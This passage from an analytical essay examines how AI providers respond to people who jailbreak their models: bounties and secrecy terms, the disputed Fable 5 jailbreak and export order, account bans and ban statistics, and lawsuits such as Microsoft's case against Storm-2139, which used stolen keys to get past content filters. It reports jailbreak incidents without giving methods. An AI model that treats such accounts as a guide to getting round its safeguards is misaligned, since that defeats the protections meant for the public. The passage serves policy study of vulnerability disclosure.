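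The two authors suspect that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger, which a victim could later use to argue negligence. This is plausible, but a small team with a full inbox could equally leave one email unanswered, and in both cases the finder learns that careful reporting got them nothing.

### Secrecy clauses

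A reward that requires a non-disclosure agreement may deter the people it is meant to attract, those who would otherwise publish, because they want to be able to talk about what they found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the choice as locking up a finding indefinitely or, as many jailbreakers prefer, posting it on X.

When OpenAI launched its biological bounty for GPT-5.5, the reaction on Hacker News, a technology forum, was mostly critical. Commenters complained that the bounty's confidentiality agreement would silence participants and that anyone whose submission OpenAI rejected would have no recourse. One of them was interested in the work but thought the secrecy was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence, because annoyed people comment more than contented ones and some of the critics would never have applied anyway. But they show that at least a few people with relevant interests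 saw the agreement as a reason not to apply.

Anthropic now runs two programs that would make a useful comparison. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its biological program pays but restricts publication, while its cyber program for Fable 5 pays nothing and requires no non-disclosure agreement. Anyone can submit a jailbreak to the cyber program and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report it to other affected companies in the meantime.

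Counting the useful reports each program receives and the public posts on the same subjects would help show how much finders value money compared with the freedom to publish. The comparison would still be rough, because far more people know how to test a model on hacking than on biological weapons, and because Anthropic opened the cyber program after weeks of headlines about cyber jailbreaks.

Secrecy clauses are meant to prevent leaks of biological jailbreaks, which could do great harm, but companies can protect the dangerous details without hiding everything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping prompts and harmful outputs confidential while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. OpenAI has published a similar summary. Its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests, disclosed that the UK AI Security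 Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks before release, often within hours. An academic could build a reputation on a summary like that, but a hobbyist who wants to show off the trick itself would probably be less satisfied.

Besides the secrecy terms, a provider's commitments to government can affect who sees a private report. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify government officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. Some researchers will be glad that officials hear of a serious danger, but a pseudonymous hobbyist may be less comfortable, even if the company passes on only the method.

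### Criminal buyers

A bounty may also have to compete with black-market buyers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has called the lack of legitimate, well-paid reporting channels a risk, because a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak instead of reporting it.

High prices for iPhone flaws have reduced public disclosure, but at least some of the flaws went to secret buyers instead of to Apple. On an iPhone, "jailbreaking" means removing Apple's restrictions on what the owner can install. Hobbyists used to release free tools for it, but these have become rare over the past decade, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Проблема у самому чипі*, which cites TechCrunch. The flaws behind the tools now fetch high prices on the black market, and people who have one gain little by sharing it openly, because Apple would then fix it.

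AI jailbreaks are probably harder to sell at such prices. A buyer who gets the text can resell it, and each use leaves a record on the provider's servers that may lead to a block. This may be why Kriminal.ai rents out access to a jailbroken model instead of selling the method. A jailbreak could still be worth far more than $35,000 to a criminal group if it reliably helped with profitable attacks.

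A provider's reward has to compete with that price only for people who would seriously consider selling to criminals. Most researchers wouldn't sell to them at any price, and many hobbyists would be afraid to. Those who would consider it will also weigh the risk of being arrested or cheated by the buyer, so a legitimate $20,000 may look better than $40,000 promised by a stranger on Telegram. But some jailbreaks may not qualify for any legitimate reward, and a person with an unusual fraud jailbreak may find buyers only on Telegram.

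### The Fable 5 dispute

Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and Pliny the Liberator announced the disputed jailbreak within about two days. Pliny posted the screenshots along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt, and said the method had produced useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic rejected the claim and told SecurityWeek that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

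We can't tell from the June post whether a reward would have kept Pliny from going public, because apparently no payment was available. The finding didn't fit the narrow terms of Anthropic's only paid program for jailbreaks, and the company's cyber reporting program didn't open until June 30.

An earlier episode is a slightly better test. In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, and started a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in them. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) reports that Pliny announced a jailbreak on X almost immediately instead of submitting it privately. The prize evidently did not persuade Pliny to wait, but the challenge asked for new risks, so a familiar kind of jailbreak may have had little chance of winning. OpenAI also could not fix copies that people had already downloaded, which removed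 one of the usual reasons for giving a company time before publishing.

But public attention came quickly in both cases, and Anthropic's denial didn't settle the matter for everyone. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the widely read security blog Schneier on Security, stated flatly that the model's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". A finder who wants to be known can get such coverage even when the provider disputes the result, so a bounty that keeps the finding secret has to pay enough to make up for the lost coverage.

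Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5 separately, and their report led to the export controls. Their findings reached the Trump administration partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to the White House. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon also sells access to Claude through its cloud business. A bounty of $35,000 could hardly have influenced a company of that size, so the case provides almost no evidence on whether rewards lead people to report privately.

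Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, to review the findings. She had created Microsoft's first bug bounty and helped write the international standards for handling reports of software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the findings showed no bypass of the safeguards. The researchers had asked the model for ordinary defensive work on flawed code and then done several further steps by hand. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix this and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

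Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so other specialists couldn't easily check her reading at the time. She also said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to Willison's (2026) *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, a page of his software blog that follows the dispute day by day. Kahn adds, in support of the other side, that the model had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

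Anthropic's position lies between Moussouris's and the government's. It accepted that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard but classed the jailbreak as minor. The new classifier's false alarms suggest that she was partly right about the drawbacks of a fix, though it isn't clear how much they hurt defenders.

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and gave no details of the security concern. Willison's script for checking whether he could still use Fable 5 lost access at 9:59 that evening. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, feared the decision would set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

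An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that bringing her in may have worsened relations between Anthropic and the White House. Anyone thinking of reporting or reviewing a jailbreak could see that even a technical opinion might draw them into a political fight, and a larger bounty does little to ease that worry.

0DIN blamed Pliny's viral post for taking Fable 5 offline, whereas Anthropic traces the order to the Amazon report. Anthropic's account is probably the better one, because it reviewed that report with the government for two weeks. If so, the model was shut down over a finding that its authors had not posted online. 0DIN's version suggests that publishing a jailbreak can get a model banned, while Anthropic's suggests that a report circulating in private can do it too.

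### Pliny's decision in July

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to release it, citing the political climate and a fear that publication would get models banned. This was a change from the public claims of August 2025 and June 2026.

Only Pliny's word supports the claim that the jailbreak exists and is universal, so the claim is unconfirmed. Outsiders can't test a method they haven't seen, and Anthropic had disputed Pliny's previous claim about Fable 5. Announcing a secret jailbreak also brings some of the fame of publishing one, without the risk that somebody will try it and find that it doesn't work. The claim may still be true, and Pliny has a long record of finding jailbreaks.

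If Pliny's explanation is sincere, the change had little to do with money. Pliny enjoys breaking these models in public, which is only possible while they are available. The government took Fable 5 away from everyone, including jailbreakers, for almost three weeks. Even jailbreakers who don't care about providers or their rules therefore have a reason to be careful about what they post.

Someone who is careful about posting may still not report privately. If Pliny sent the method to the provider, fear of a ban achieved what a bounty is supposed to achieve. But Pliny may have kept it, which would have spared the public a dangerous post without telling the provider what to fix. A person who no longer trusts the government or the companies may well decide that staying silent is safest. By July, Anthropic's cyber program allowed people to report a jailbreak in Fable 5 and talk about it later,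 which might suit Pliny better than a secrecy agreement. It wouldn't have helped with a jailbreak of another company's model.

This is still one person's explanation of one decision, from a summer when a lot was changing at once. Pliny is also far better known than most jailbreakers. An anonymous student with 50 followers has no reason to expect a post to reach the White House, and has much more reason to care about $35,000.

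## What does banning the account achieve?

A provider that has traced a jailbreak to an account can close the account in seconds, without involving a lawyer or learning the owner's name. It might hope to stop that person, deter others, show regulators that it enforces its rules, or keep the jailbreak from being used. A ban can't stop other people from using a jailbreak that has been published, and how well it achieves the other aims depends largely on what the person loses along with the account.

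### The rules on bans and appeals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid users to bypass safeguards and can close accounts for it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, prohibit bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI can suspend or close an account if the user breaks the terms or if it decides that their use could cause risk or harm to anyone. That wording is probably broad enough to cover a failed jailbreak attempt. In its separate usage policies, OpenAI also threatens unspecified "other penalties" for circumventing safeguards, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

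Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) treats manipulating a model into breaking Google's policies as circumventing safety filters. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific work, but the policy doesn't explain how a researcher could get one. On the policy's enforcement page, Google warns that it may respond to repeated violations by restricting a person's use of its AI products, their whole Google account, or both.

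Google acts more gradually against developers who build on its Gemini models. Under its *Abuse monitoring* guidelines, the company may email the developer to ask what they are doing, limit their use for a while, or suspend them temporarily. It closes accounts only as a last resort and for serious violations. It keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to look for misuse.

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy forbids users from giving a banned person access to their accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations, breaches of the terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported locations as grounds for a ban.

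All three companies accept appeals. Anthropic's users have to log in with the banned account to reach the form, and they can usually export at least some of their data from the same screen. At OpenAI, a rejected appeal may not be final. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on the company's forum, a user with years of work in a deactivated account wanted at least to get the data back. The user had received an automated rejection, and support staff told them to appeal again but couldn't say how long a review would take.

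### How many accounts do providers ban?

Anthropic publishes counts every six months. The oldest counts in the table come from Anthropic (2025). The appeal counts for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that repeats Anthropic's figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
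| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Because the company counts all violations together, we can't tell from the increase whether more people are jailbreaking Claude or Anthropic is banning a larger share of those it catches.

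Owners appealed at most about one in 20 account bans in any period. Some probably knew they had broken the rules, and others may not have found the form. We would also expect a low rate if many of the accounts were disposable and their owners moved on to the next one. Of the people who appealed, about 3% succeeded in late 2025 and nearly 11% in early 2026. The increase could be due to more mistaken bans or a more generous review.

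In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including networks used for scams, covert influence campaigns and malicious hacking. The total doesn't show how many accounts were involved or how many of them used a jailbreak.

### What the person loses

Someone who loses an account has to spend money and effort replacing it, and loses whatever the replacement can't restore. The expense, the effort and the loss all vary greatly from person to person.

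Suppose opening a new account takes $15 and half an hour, mostly to get a fresh email address and phone number. A fraudster who keeps 20 such accounts loses little when a provider closes one. A doctoral student who does all her work from a single account may lose two years of conversations, her prepaid credit and the experiment that was running that night. She could buy a new account for $15, but then she would be breaking the rules again, and her name may be on her publications. If she obeys the ban, she can't even borrow a colleague's Claude account.

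Some abusers plan for bans. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes ScopeCreep, a campaign in which Russian-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to develop Windows malware. They signed up with temporary email addresses and abandoned each account after a single session, in which they made a small improvement to their code. OpenAI banned accounts connected with the campaign, but the hackers would have lost nothing from a ban on an account they had already abandoned.

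Identity checks can make bans harder to evade, because a person can get a second email address much more easily than a second passport. OpenAI already requires some users to verify their identity or age, and may deactivate the accounts of those who don't. If a provider checked everyone and kept a record of whom it had banned, a banned user would need a stolen or borrowed identity for each new account.

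But thieves already use stolen business credentials, and people who buy jailbroken access through a reseller never have to show the provider identification. Strict identity checks would also put off pseudonymous hobbyists, including some who might have reported what they found. A mistaken ban would become much more serious, since the student could no longer come back under any account.

The effect of a ban depends as much on the value of the account as on the price of a new one. If Google restricts a whole account, the owner may lose access to email, photos and documents that have nothing to do with AI. That threat is frightening to an ordinary person who has used the same address for 15 years, but an abuser can avoid it by opening a separate Google account only for abuse. Extending a ban to more services therefore mainly increases the punishment for people who have used their account honestly.

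Criminals can also become dependent on a provider. If a group runs its daily business through one provider, with saved instructions and staff trained to use them, closing all its accounts at once can disrupt that business. The provider is most likely to hurt such a group if it finds all the accounts before banning any, because banning them one at a time warns the group to move its work elsewhere.

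### Why the jailbreak survives

If only one person knows a jailbreak, banning them may stop its use until they return or tell someone else. The jailbreak still works, though, and the banned person now has a grievance.

Once a jailbreak is published, the provider can ban the people who copy it only after they have started using it. Suppose 50 new people try a published jailbreak every day, and the provider takes two days on average to find and ban each one. At any moment, about 50 × 2 = 100 people have working access. After a month, the provider has banned roughly 1,400 accounts, but about 100 people are still using the jailbreak because new users replace the banned ones.

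If a faster provider bans each person within two hours, only about four people have access at once, and each gets far fewer answers. This helps when a harmful project takes days of follow-up questions, but does little when a single answer is enough to do damage.

The number of people using the jailbreak falls to zero only if new people stop trying it or the method stops working. Banning the person who posted it achieves neither, since the post stays on the forum and other people have probably saved it. A provider that can recognize the jailbreak within minutes can often use the same signal to block the answer, which protects against everyone who copies the method, including people with accounts the provider has never seen. Sometimes the signal appears only after a long conversation or across several accounts, and then a ban may be the best the provider can do until it has a better classifier.

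The threat of a ban may reduce the number of newcomers. Of the 1,000 people who copied the forum jailbreak in the earlier example, only ten wanted the dangerous answer. Suppose the threat deters nine in ten of the other 990 but none of the ten, who have spare accounts. The provider then has 109 people to examine instead of 1,000. It has prevented none of the serious harm, but it has a much better chance of finding the ten.

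### What other people learn from a ban

A ban can more easily deter people from copying a jailbreak than persuade the next person who finds one to report it privately. Someone who reports a jailbreak has broken the same rule as someone who keeps it secret, and has also told the provider who they are.

Suppose a provider traces one in ten of the people who find a jailbreak and stay silent, and bans everyone it traces. Reporting is then safer than staying silent only if the provider bans fewer than one in ten of the people who report. A provider may well be that lenient, but this encourages reporting only if people believe it. Without a public promise that people trust, a strict policy on bans may reduce both published jailbreaks and reports.

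People also need to know what a ban was for, but they may learn little. OpenAI closed log4j's account in October 2026 for "Cyber Abuse". According to Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, log4j used OpenAI's tools to hack a Samsung television and suspected that a "primitive classifier" had caused the ban. CafeF reports that log4j also lost about $500 and several accumulated resets of the account's usage limits.

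The link between the television and the ban remains unproven. log4j's post about losing the account didn't mention the television, and log4j wrote elsewhere that they had worked only on various executable files. As of October 28, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity set off the flag, according to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. IBTimes UK reports that Tarun Gogineni, the OpenAI engineer who called such blocks largely accidental, also wrote that the company was fixing the problem and that its coding tool, Codex, doesn't prohibit reverse engineering. He was speaking generally and did not explain log4j's ban. Most of what is known about the case comes from log4j, and nobody has suggested that it involved a jailbreak.

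Other researchers can learn little from the ban. They can't tell whether reverse engineering is safe, is safe only some of the time, or had nothing to do with the ban. A cautious researcher would avoid anything similar, including work that OpenAI permits. The appeals gave no clearer guidance. CafeF mentions one user who received a form rejection in less than an hour, and another who reportedly got an account back about 20 minutes after several appeals. Neither story has been independently confirmed.

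OpenAI also gives some vetted security workers access to a specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders. In OpenAI's own test, that model completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. If those figures are right, the ordinary model already gives almost no such help to people who haven't jailbroken it, so banning a researcher whose requests it refuses adds little protection.

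A provider could explain its bans more fully, but a precise explanation also shows abusers which behavior to change. It could at least name the general activity without revealing how it detected it. A researcher would learn much more from "You asked for working attack code against a system you don't own" than from "Cyber Abuse", and an abuser would learn little new.

### Does a ban satisfy regulators?

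Bans give a provider something to count and report. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to account for how they handle illegal content, so Anthropic has to publish information about its moderation. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions action against violating accounts, detection systems and the blocking of harmful web links. A company that found serious abuse and left the account open would have trouble explaining that to a regulator.

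A ban also creates a record that the company knew about a user. In the Canadian mass shooting case, the ban showed that OpenAI had enforced its rules, but also that it had noticed a problem before the shooting.

Bans offer even less protection when officials are worried about the model itself. After the Amazon report on Fable 5, closing every Amazon account would not have resolved the US government's concern, because someone else might have repeated the work. Anthropic's new classifier at least addressed the technique.

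### Losing an informant

The best-known example of a researcher who went public after a ban is Vasily Kravets, who worked for the security firm Advanced Monitoring in Moscow. In 2019 he found a flaw in Steam, Valve's computer game store, that could give malicious software already on a computer full control of it. He reported the flaw in May through HackerOne, which ran Valve's bug bounty, and Valve rejected the report as out of scope.

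Kravets published the flaw in early August. He also found a similar flaw and, according to VICE's *Hacker Drops Steam Zero Day After Being Banned*, asked HackerOne what to do with it because he didn't want to repeat the first dispute. Five days later he found that Valve had banned him from its bounty program. He published the second flaw on August 20 (The Next Web, 2019).

HackerOne told VICE that it had never banned Kravets from its platform. That is consistent with what Kravets wrote in Advanced Monitoring's *One more Steam Windows Client Local Privilege Escalation 0day*, that he had lost access only to Valve's program and could still use the rest of HackerOne. When he checked again after HackerOne's statement, he still couldn't report Steam flaws there.

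Two days after the second publication, Valve said that rejecting Kravets's first report had been a mistake, issued fixes and changed its rules to accept flaws of this kind. The Register's *Steam cleaned of zero-day security holes* (2019) notes that the company did not promise to lift the ban. Valve also said that it had paid more than $675,000 over two years for about 500 security issues, or roughly $1,350 each. It could probably have learned of the second flaw privately for a similar sum, or for nothing, since Kravets told VICE that he wanted a public statement from Valve rather than money.

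The ban can't explain why Kravets first went public, because Valve imposed it afterwards. The main reasons were a bad rejection and slow replies. But his question to HackerOne suggests that he was at least considering reporting the second flaw privately, and the ban removed the normal way to do that. Observers also saw Valve fix both problems soon after the second publication, when months of private reporting had achieved nothing.

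After Valve banned Kravets, he could still study Steam on his own computer, so Valve lost his reports without reducing his ability to find flaws. An AI provider can make it harder for someone to find flaws by closing their account, and still accept their reports. Anthropic takes jailbreak reports by email, and presumably a banned person can still send one. It could easily tell people this in the ban notice.

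A ban also stops the provider from seeing what the person does next. They may open a new account that the provider doesn't link to the old one, switch to a rival, or run a model at home. Matt Brown, the security consultant frustrated by overcautious safeguards, used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank. Running a model at home takes suitable hardware and some skill, so it is more realistic for experts than for casual users.

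OpenAI banned Pliny the Liberator in April 2025 and soon restored the account. Pliny later announced jailbreaks of gpt-oss and Fable 5. A lasting ban by OpenAI could not have prevented either, because people can use gpt-oss without an OpenAI account and Fable 5 belongs to Anthropic. It would have kept OpenAI from seeing Pliny's work on ChatGPT while preventing very little of Pliny's other work. A less famous person may find it much harder to get an account back, though one reversal doesn't show that fame helped.

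Keeping an account open to watch it is dangerous if the owner is planning an attack, because the model keeps helping them in the meantime. A provider can sometimes avoid choosing between watching and banning by leaving the account open and blocking dangerous answers, but that depends on safeguards the person has already bypassed once.

### When harm is under way

Bans are easiest to defend when somebody is already hurting people. The Cambodian scam operation that OpenAI banned in August 2026 was using ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police investigations. The group also used it to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. TechRadar reports that OpenAI found evidence of hundreds of victims. OpenAI also made it harder for the group to open new accounts.

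Banning the accounts interrupted the whole operation at once. A lawsuit would have taken months, and OpenAI would have needed to know whom to sue. A better classifier would have taken time to build and might have missed requests that look innocent by themselves, such as translating a message about a visa. The group may have switched to another model or regained access, but closing the accounts took little effort, and even a few days' interruption is worthwhile when people are losing their savings.

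In the earlier example, the owner of account A got six forbidden answers and then stopped, so a ban would not interrupt anything. The provider could still suspend the account temporarily if the answers were dangerous enough, or email the owner to ask what they were working on, as Google does with some developers. An abuser would probably lie or ignore the email, but a student with an unfinished report might submit the report.

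## When can a provider take legal action, and whom does it deter?

A provider needs a person's name, a court with power over them, and a legal claim that fits what they did to win damages or a court order against them. The available claims fit people who steal or resell access to a model much better than they fit people who type a jailbreak into an account they pay for. But few hobbyists know this, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive to fight.

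### Breach of contract

The terms that forbid jailbreaking are a contract with anyone who opens an account. In 2024 a group of AI researchers warned on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, that such terms let companies sue researchers as well as close their accounts.

To win, the provider has to show that the person agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. The loss is the hardest of these to show. US courts generally award enough money to put the provider in the position it would have been in if the user had kept to the terms. In the earlier example, the six forbidden answers that account A received cost the provider perhaps a few cents of computing. The provider could also claim for the staff time it spent tracing A and building a new classifier, but A's owner could reply that the flaw was already there and the provider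 would have wanted to fix it anyway. A court might also order the owner to stop, though a ban does much the same without the expense of a lawsuit.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a provider often can't enforce one against thieves. When Microsoft sued a group that used its customers' stolen credentials, none of its seven claims was for breach of contract, because only the customers had signed the agreement. Microsoft did include a contract claim in a 2026 lawsuit against people who had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts themselves and sold what they obtained to cybercriminals, according to internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026).

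### Computer-crime law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. A company can also sue under the act, but it must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts that Congress passed the act in 1986 with skilled criminals who break into computerized data files in mind.

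For years, US courts disagreed about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covered people who had permission to use a computer but used it in a forbidden way. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that whether someone broke the law by sending queries to a machine-learning system depended partly on which region's courts heard the case. Where judges read the act broadly, companies could use it against almost anyone who broke a website's terms of service.

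The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was supposed to use only for police work. The Court ruled that he had not broken the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and his login covered the database. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a written rule can close it or only a technical barrier can.

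The owner of account A had a valid login and permission to send prompts. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), after *Van Buren*, misusing a service that one may lawfully access does not violate the CFAA. Park and Albert reach a similar conclusion about researchers who use only public resources or valid credentials issued to them, in a legal guide quoted in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025).

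The provider's best reply is that its classifier is a gate and a jailbreak gets past it. Albert, Penney and Kumar examined this problem in *Ignore Safety Directions: Violate the CFAA?* (2024). The Court's gate analogy suits a computer with separate areas, but a language model generates dangerous and harmless replies with the same machinery, and the user reaches both through the same text box. A judge could call the classifier a barrier, since it blocks some output, or a way of enforcing rules about use, since every customer may send text and the provider's own system produces whatever comes back. The 2025 paper, citing Albert and colleagues, still described the CFAA's application to attacks on AI as "a significant open question".

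A ban may strengthen the provider's case. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and tried to block it. A person who returns under a new account after a ban and a similar letter would find it harder to argue that they still had access rights. The decision predates *Van Buren*, so a court might now rule differently.

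British law may give providers slightly more room. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorized access to a program or data, and it ties authorization to the kind of access a person has consent for. A prosecutor could argue that a customer has consent to use Claude but not to get past its safeguards. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems covers access that infringes a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Its preamble says that breaking terms of service should not by itself be grounds for prosecution. A provider in the EU would therefore have to persuade a court that its classifier is a security measure and that the user broke through it.

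### The anti-circumvention rule

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, and distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose. Congress passed the law in 1998, when film and music companies were worried about copying.

A provider is unlikely to own a copyright in the answer a jailbreak normally produces, such as a recipe for a poison, so to bring a copyright claim it has to argue that the protected work is its software. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes the company's content filters as creative works and argues that people who got past them gained unlawful access to parts of its software. This argument is weak when applied to an ordinary jailbreaker, who never sees or copies the filter's code.

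If courts accepted a DMCA claim, though, the provider would not have to prove a loss. It could ask for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of its actual damages. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts, which would total between $500,000 and $6.25 million on one claim. If each of A's six answers counted as one act, A's owner could owe between $1,200 and $15,000. The rule against distributing tools might also apply to the owner of account B, who posted the method on a forum, if a court treated the text as a circumvention tool.

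### Government policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify.

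This policy gives researchers limited protection. The department can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue. It was also written for research on security flaws. A jailbreak that produces instructions for making malware probably counts as a security flaw, but a prosecutor may not count one that gets a model to write racist jokes.

Researchers also asked for an exemption from Section 1201, the DMCA's rule against circumvention, so that they could study bias and other harmful output in AI models. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused, on the Copyright Office's advice. The office concluded that the obstacles researchers had described, such as account bans and terms of service, came from the companies' control of their own platforms and not from Section 1201. If a company now sued a researcher under Section 1201 for typing prompts, the researcher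 could point out that the office had not seen the section as the main obstacle. The government reconsiders exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027. An exemption would protect only the act of circumvention, so people who distribute tools would still be at risk.

Two European governments have moved toward protecting researchers. In December 2025, the UK's security minister said the government wanted to give researchers who find and report flaws a defence under the Computer Misuse Act. The same month, Portugal exempted some security research from punishment, on conditions that include prompt reporting and no profit beyond normal professional pay. It is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw under the Portuguese law.

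### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

The best-documented lawsuit by an AI provider over bypassed safeguards involves a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed somebody generating prohibited images with its customers' API keys, the codes that identify a paying account to its servers. It concluded that the keys were stolen. According to the complaint, the group built software that let others use the stolen accounts, sold access to it, and taught buyers how to make harmful content. Microsoft also alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

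Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. In February 2025 it named four of them and said they were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam (Microsoft, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, 2025). It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing referrals to police in the US and abroad.

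The CFAA claims are much stronger here than they would be against account A, because Microsoft's servers were open only to customers with valid credentials and the defendants allegedly used other people's. The content of the images hardly matters to these claims. Microsoft also sued three people in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark who had used the stolen access but did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules.

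The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The seizure worked even though several defendants lived beyond the court's reach, because the group depended on services in the United States. Microsoft justified suing in Virginia partly on the grounds that the organizations running the .org and .net address systems are based there. Sellers need a place where customers can find their product, and a court can often close it without arresting anyone.

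Microsoft says the case had a powerful deterrent effect. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group speculated in their chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were. Some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, and some posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs. These reactions show that the group noticed the lawsuit and that some members were frightened, but not how many stopped. Microsoft also says in its complaint that the use of the stolen credentials would have continued past September 2024 if it had not replaced them, so it had cut off that access about three months before it sued.

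The lawsuit helped Microsoft identify the people involved. Microsoft said the initial filing had let it gather more information about the operation, and two months later it had names. A provider that can trace the activity only as far as a reseller's account might sue for the same reason, because a court can order other companies to hand over records.

The outcome of this case is less clear. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists the company's operations up to June 2026, mentions the seized domains but no judgment, arrest or payment in the case. It reports arrests or prison sentences in some other cases, including two to three years for members of a phishing group in Egypt.

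A judgment might not bring in any money either. In April 2026 Spotify and several music publishers won a $322 million judgment against Anna's Archive, an online library of pirated material. Most of the award was for circumvention. No one appeared in court for the site, and the plaintiffs are unlikely to receive the money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026). The order to companies hosting the site was probably more useful to the plaintiffs than the award.

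### Suits over finding or publishing a jailbreak

Microsoft links the defendants in the Storm-2139 case to stolen access, so the case doesn't show what a provider would do about somebody who only found or published a jailbreak. There is no well-known lawsuit against someone for that alone. Legal scholars still called the legal question open in 2025, which suggests that no court had decided such a case. Providers may still have tried, because parties can settle early and lawyers' threatening letters usually leave no public record.

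OpenAI came close to making such an accusation in its dispute with *The New York Times*. The newspaper sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and used answers it had obtained from ChatGPT as evidence. In early 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and argued that the newspaper had hacked its products to get those answers. OpenAI was defending itself and did not sue over the testing, but the researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute cited the episode as a sign that people who test AI models face a real legal risk. Good research sometimes embarrasses a company and costs it money, and a company is most likely to describe testing as hacking when the results do either.

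### How researchers respond to legal threats

In a 2016 government survey of roughly 400 researchers, 60% said the threat of legal action was a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The same survey found that most researchers coordinated with companies, so many apparently report flaws despite worrying about legal action, perhaps after checking how the company has treated others.

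The survey asked what people might do, so the 60% doesn't measure how many reports companies lost. It also reached people who still worked in security, so it probably missed those who gave up after a threat or never started.

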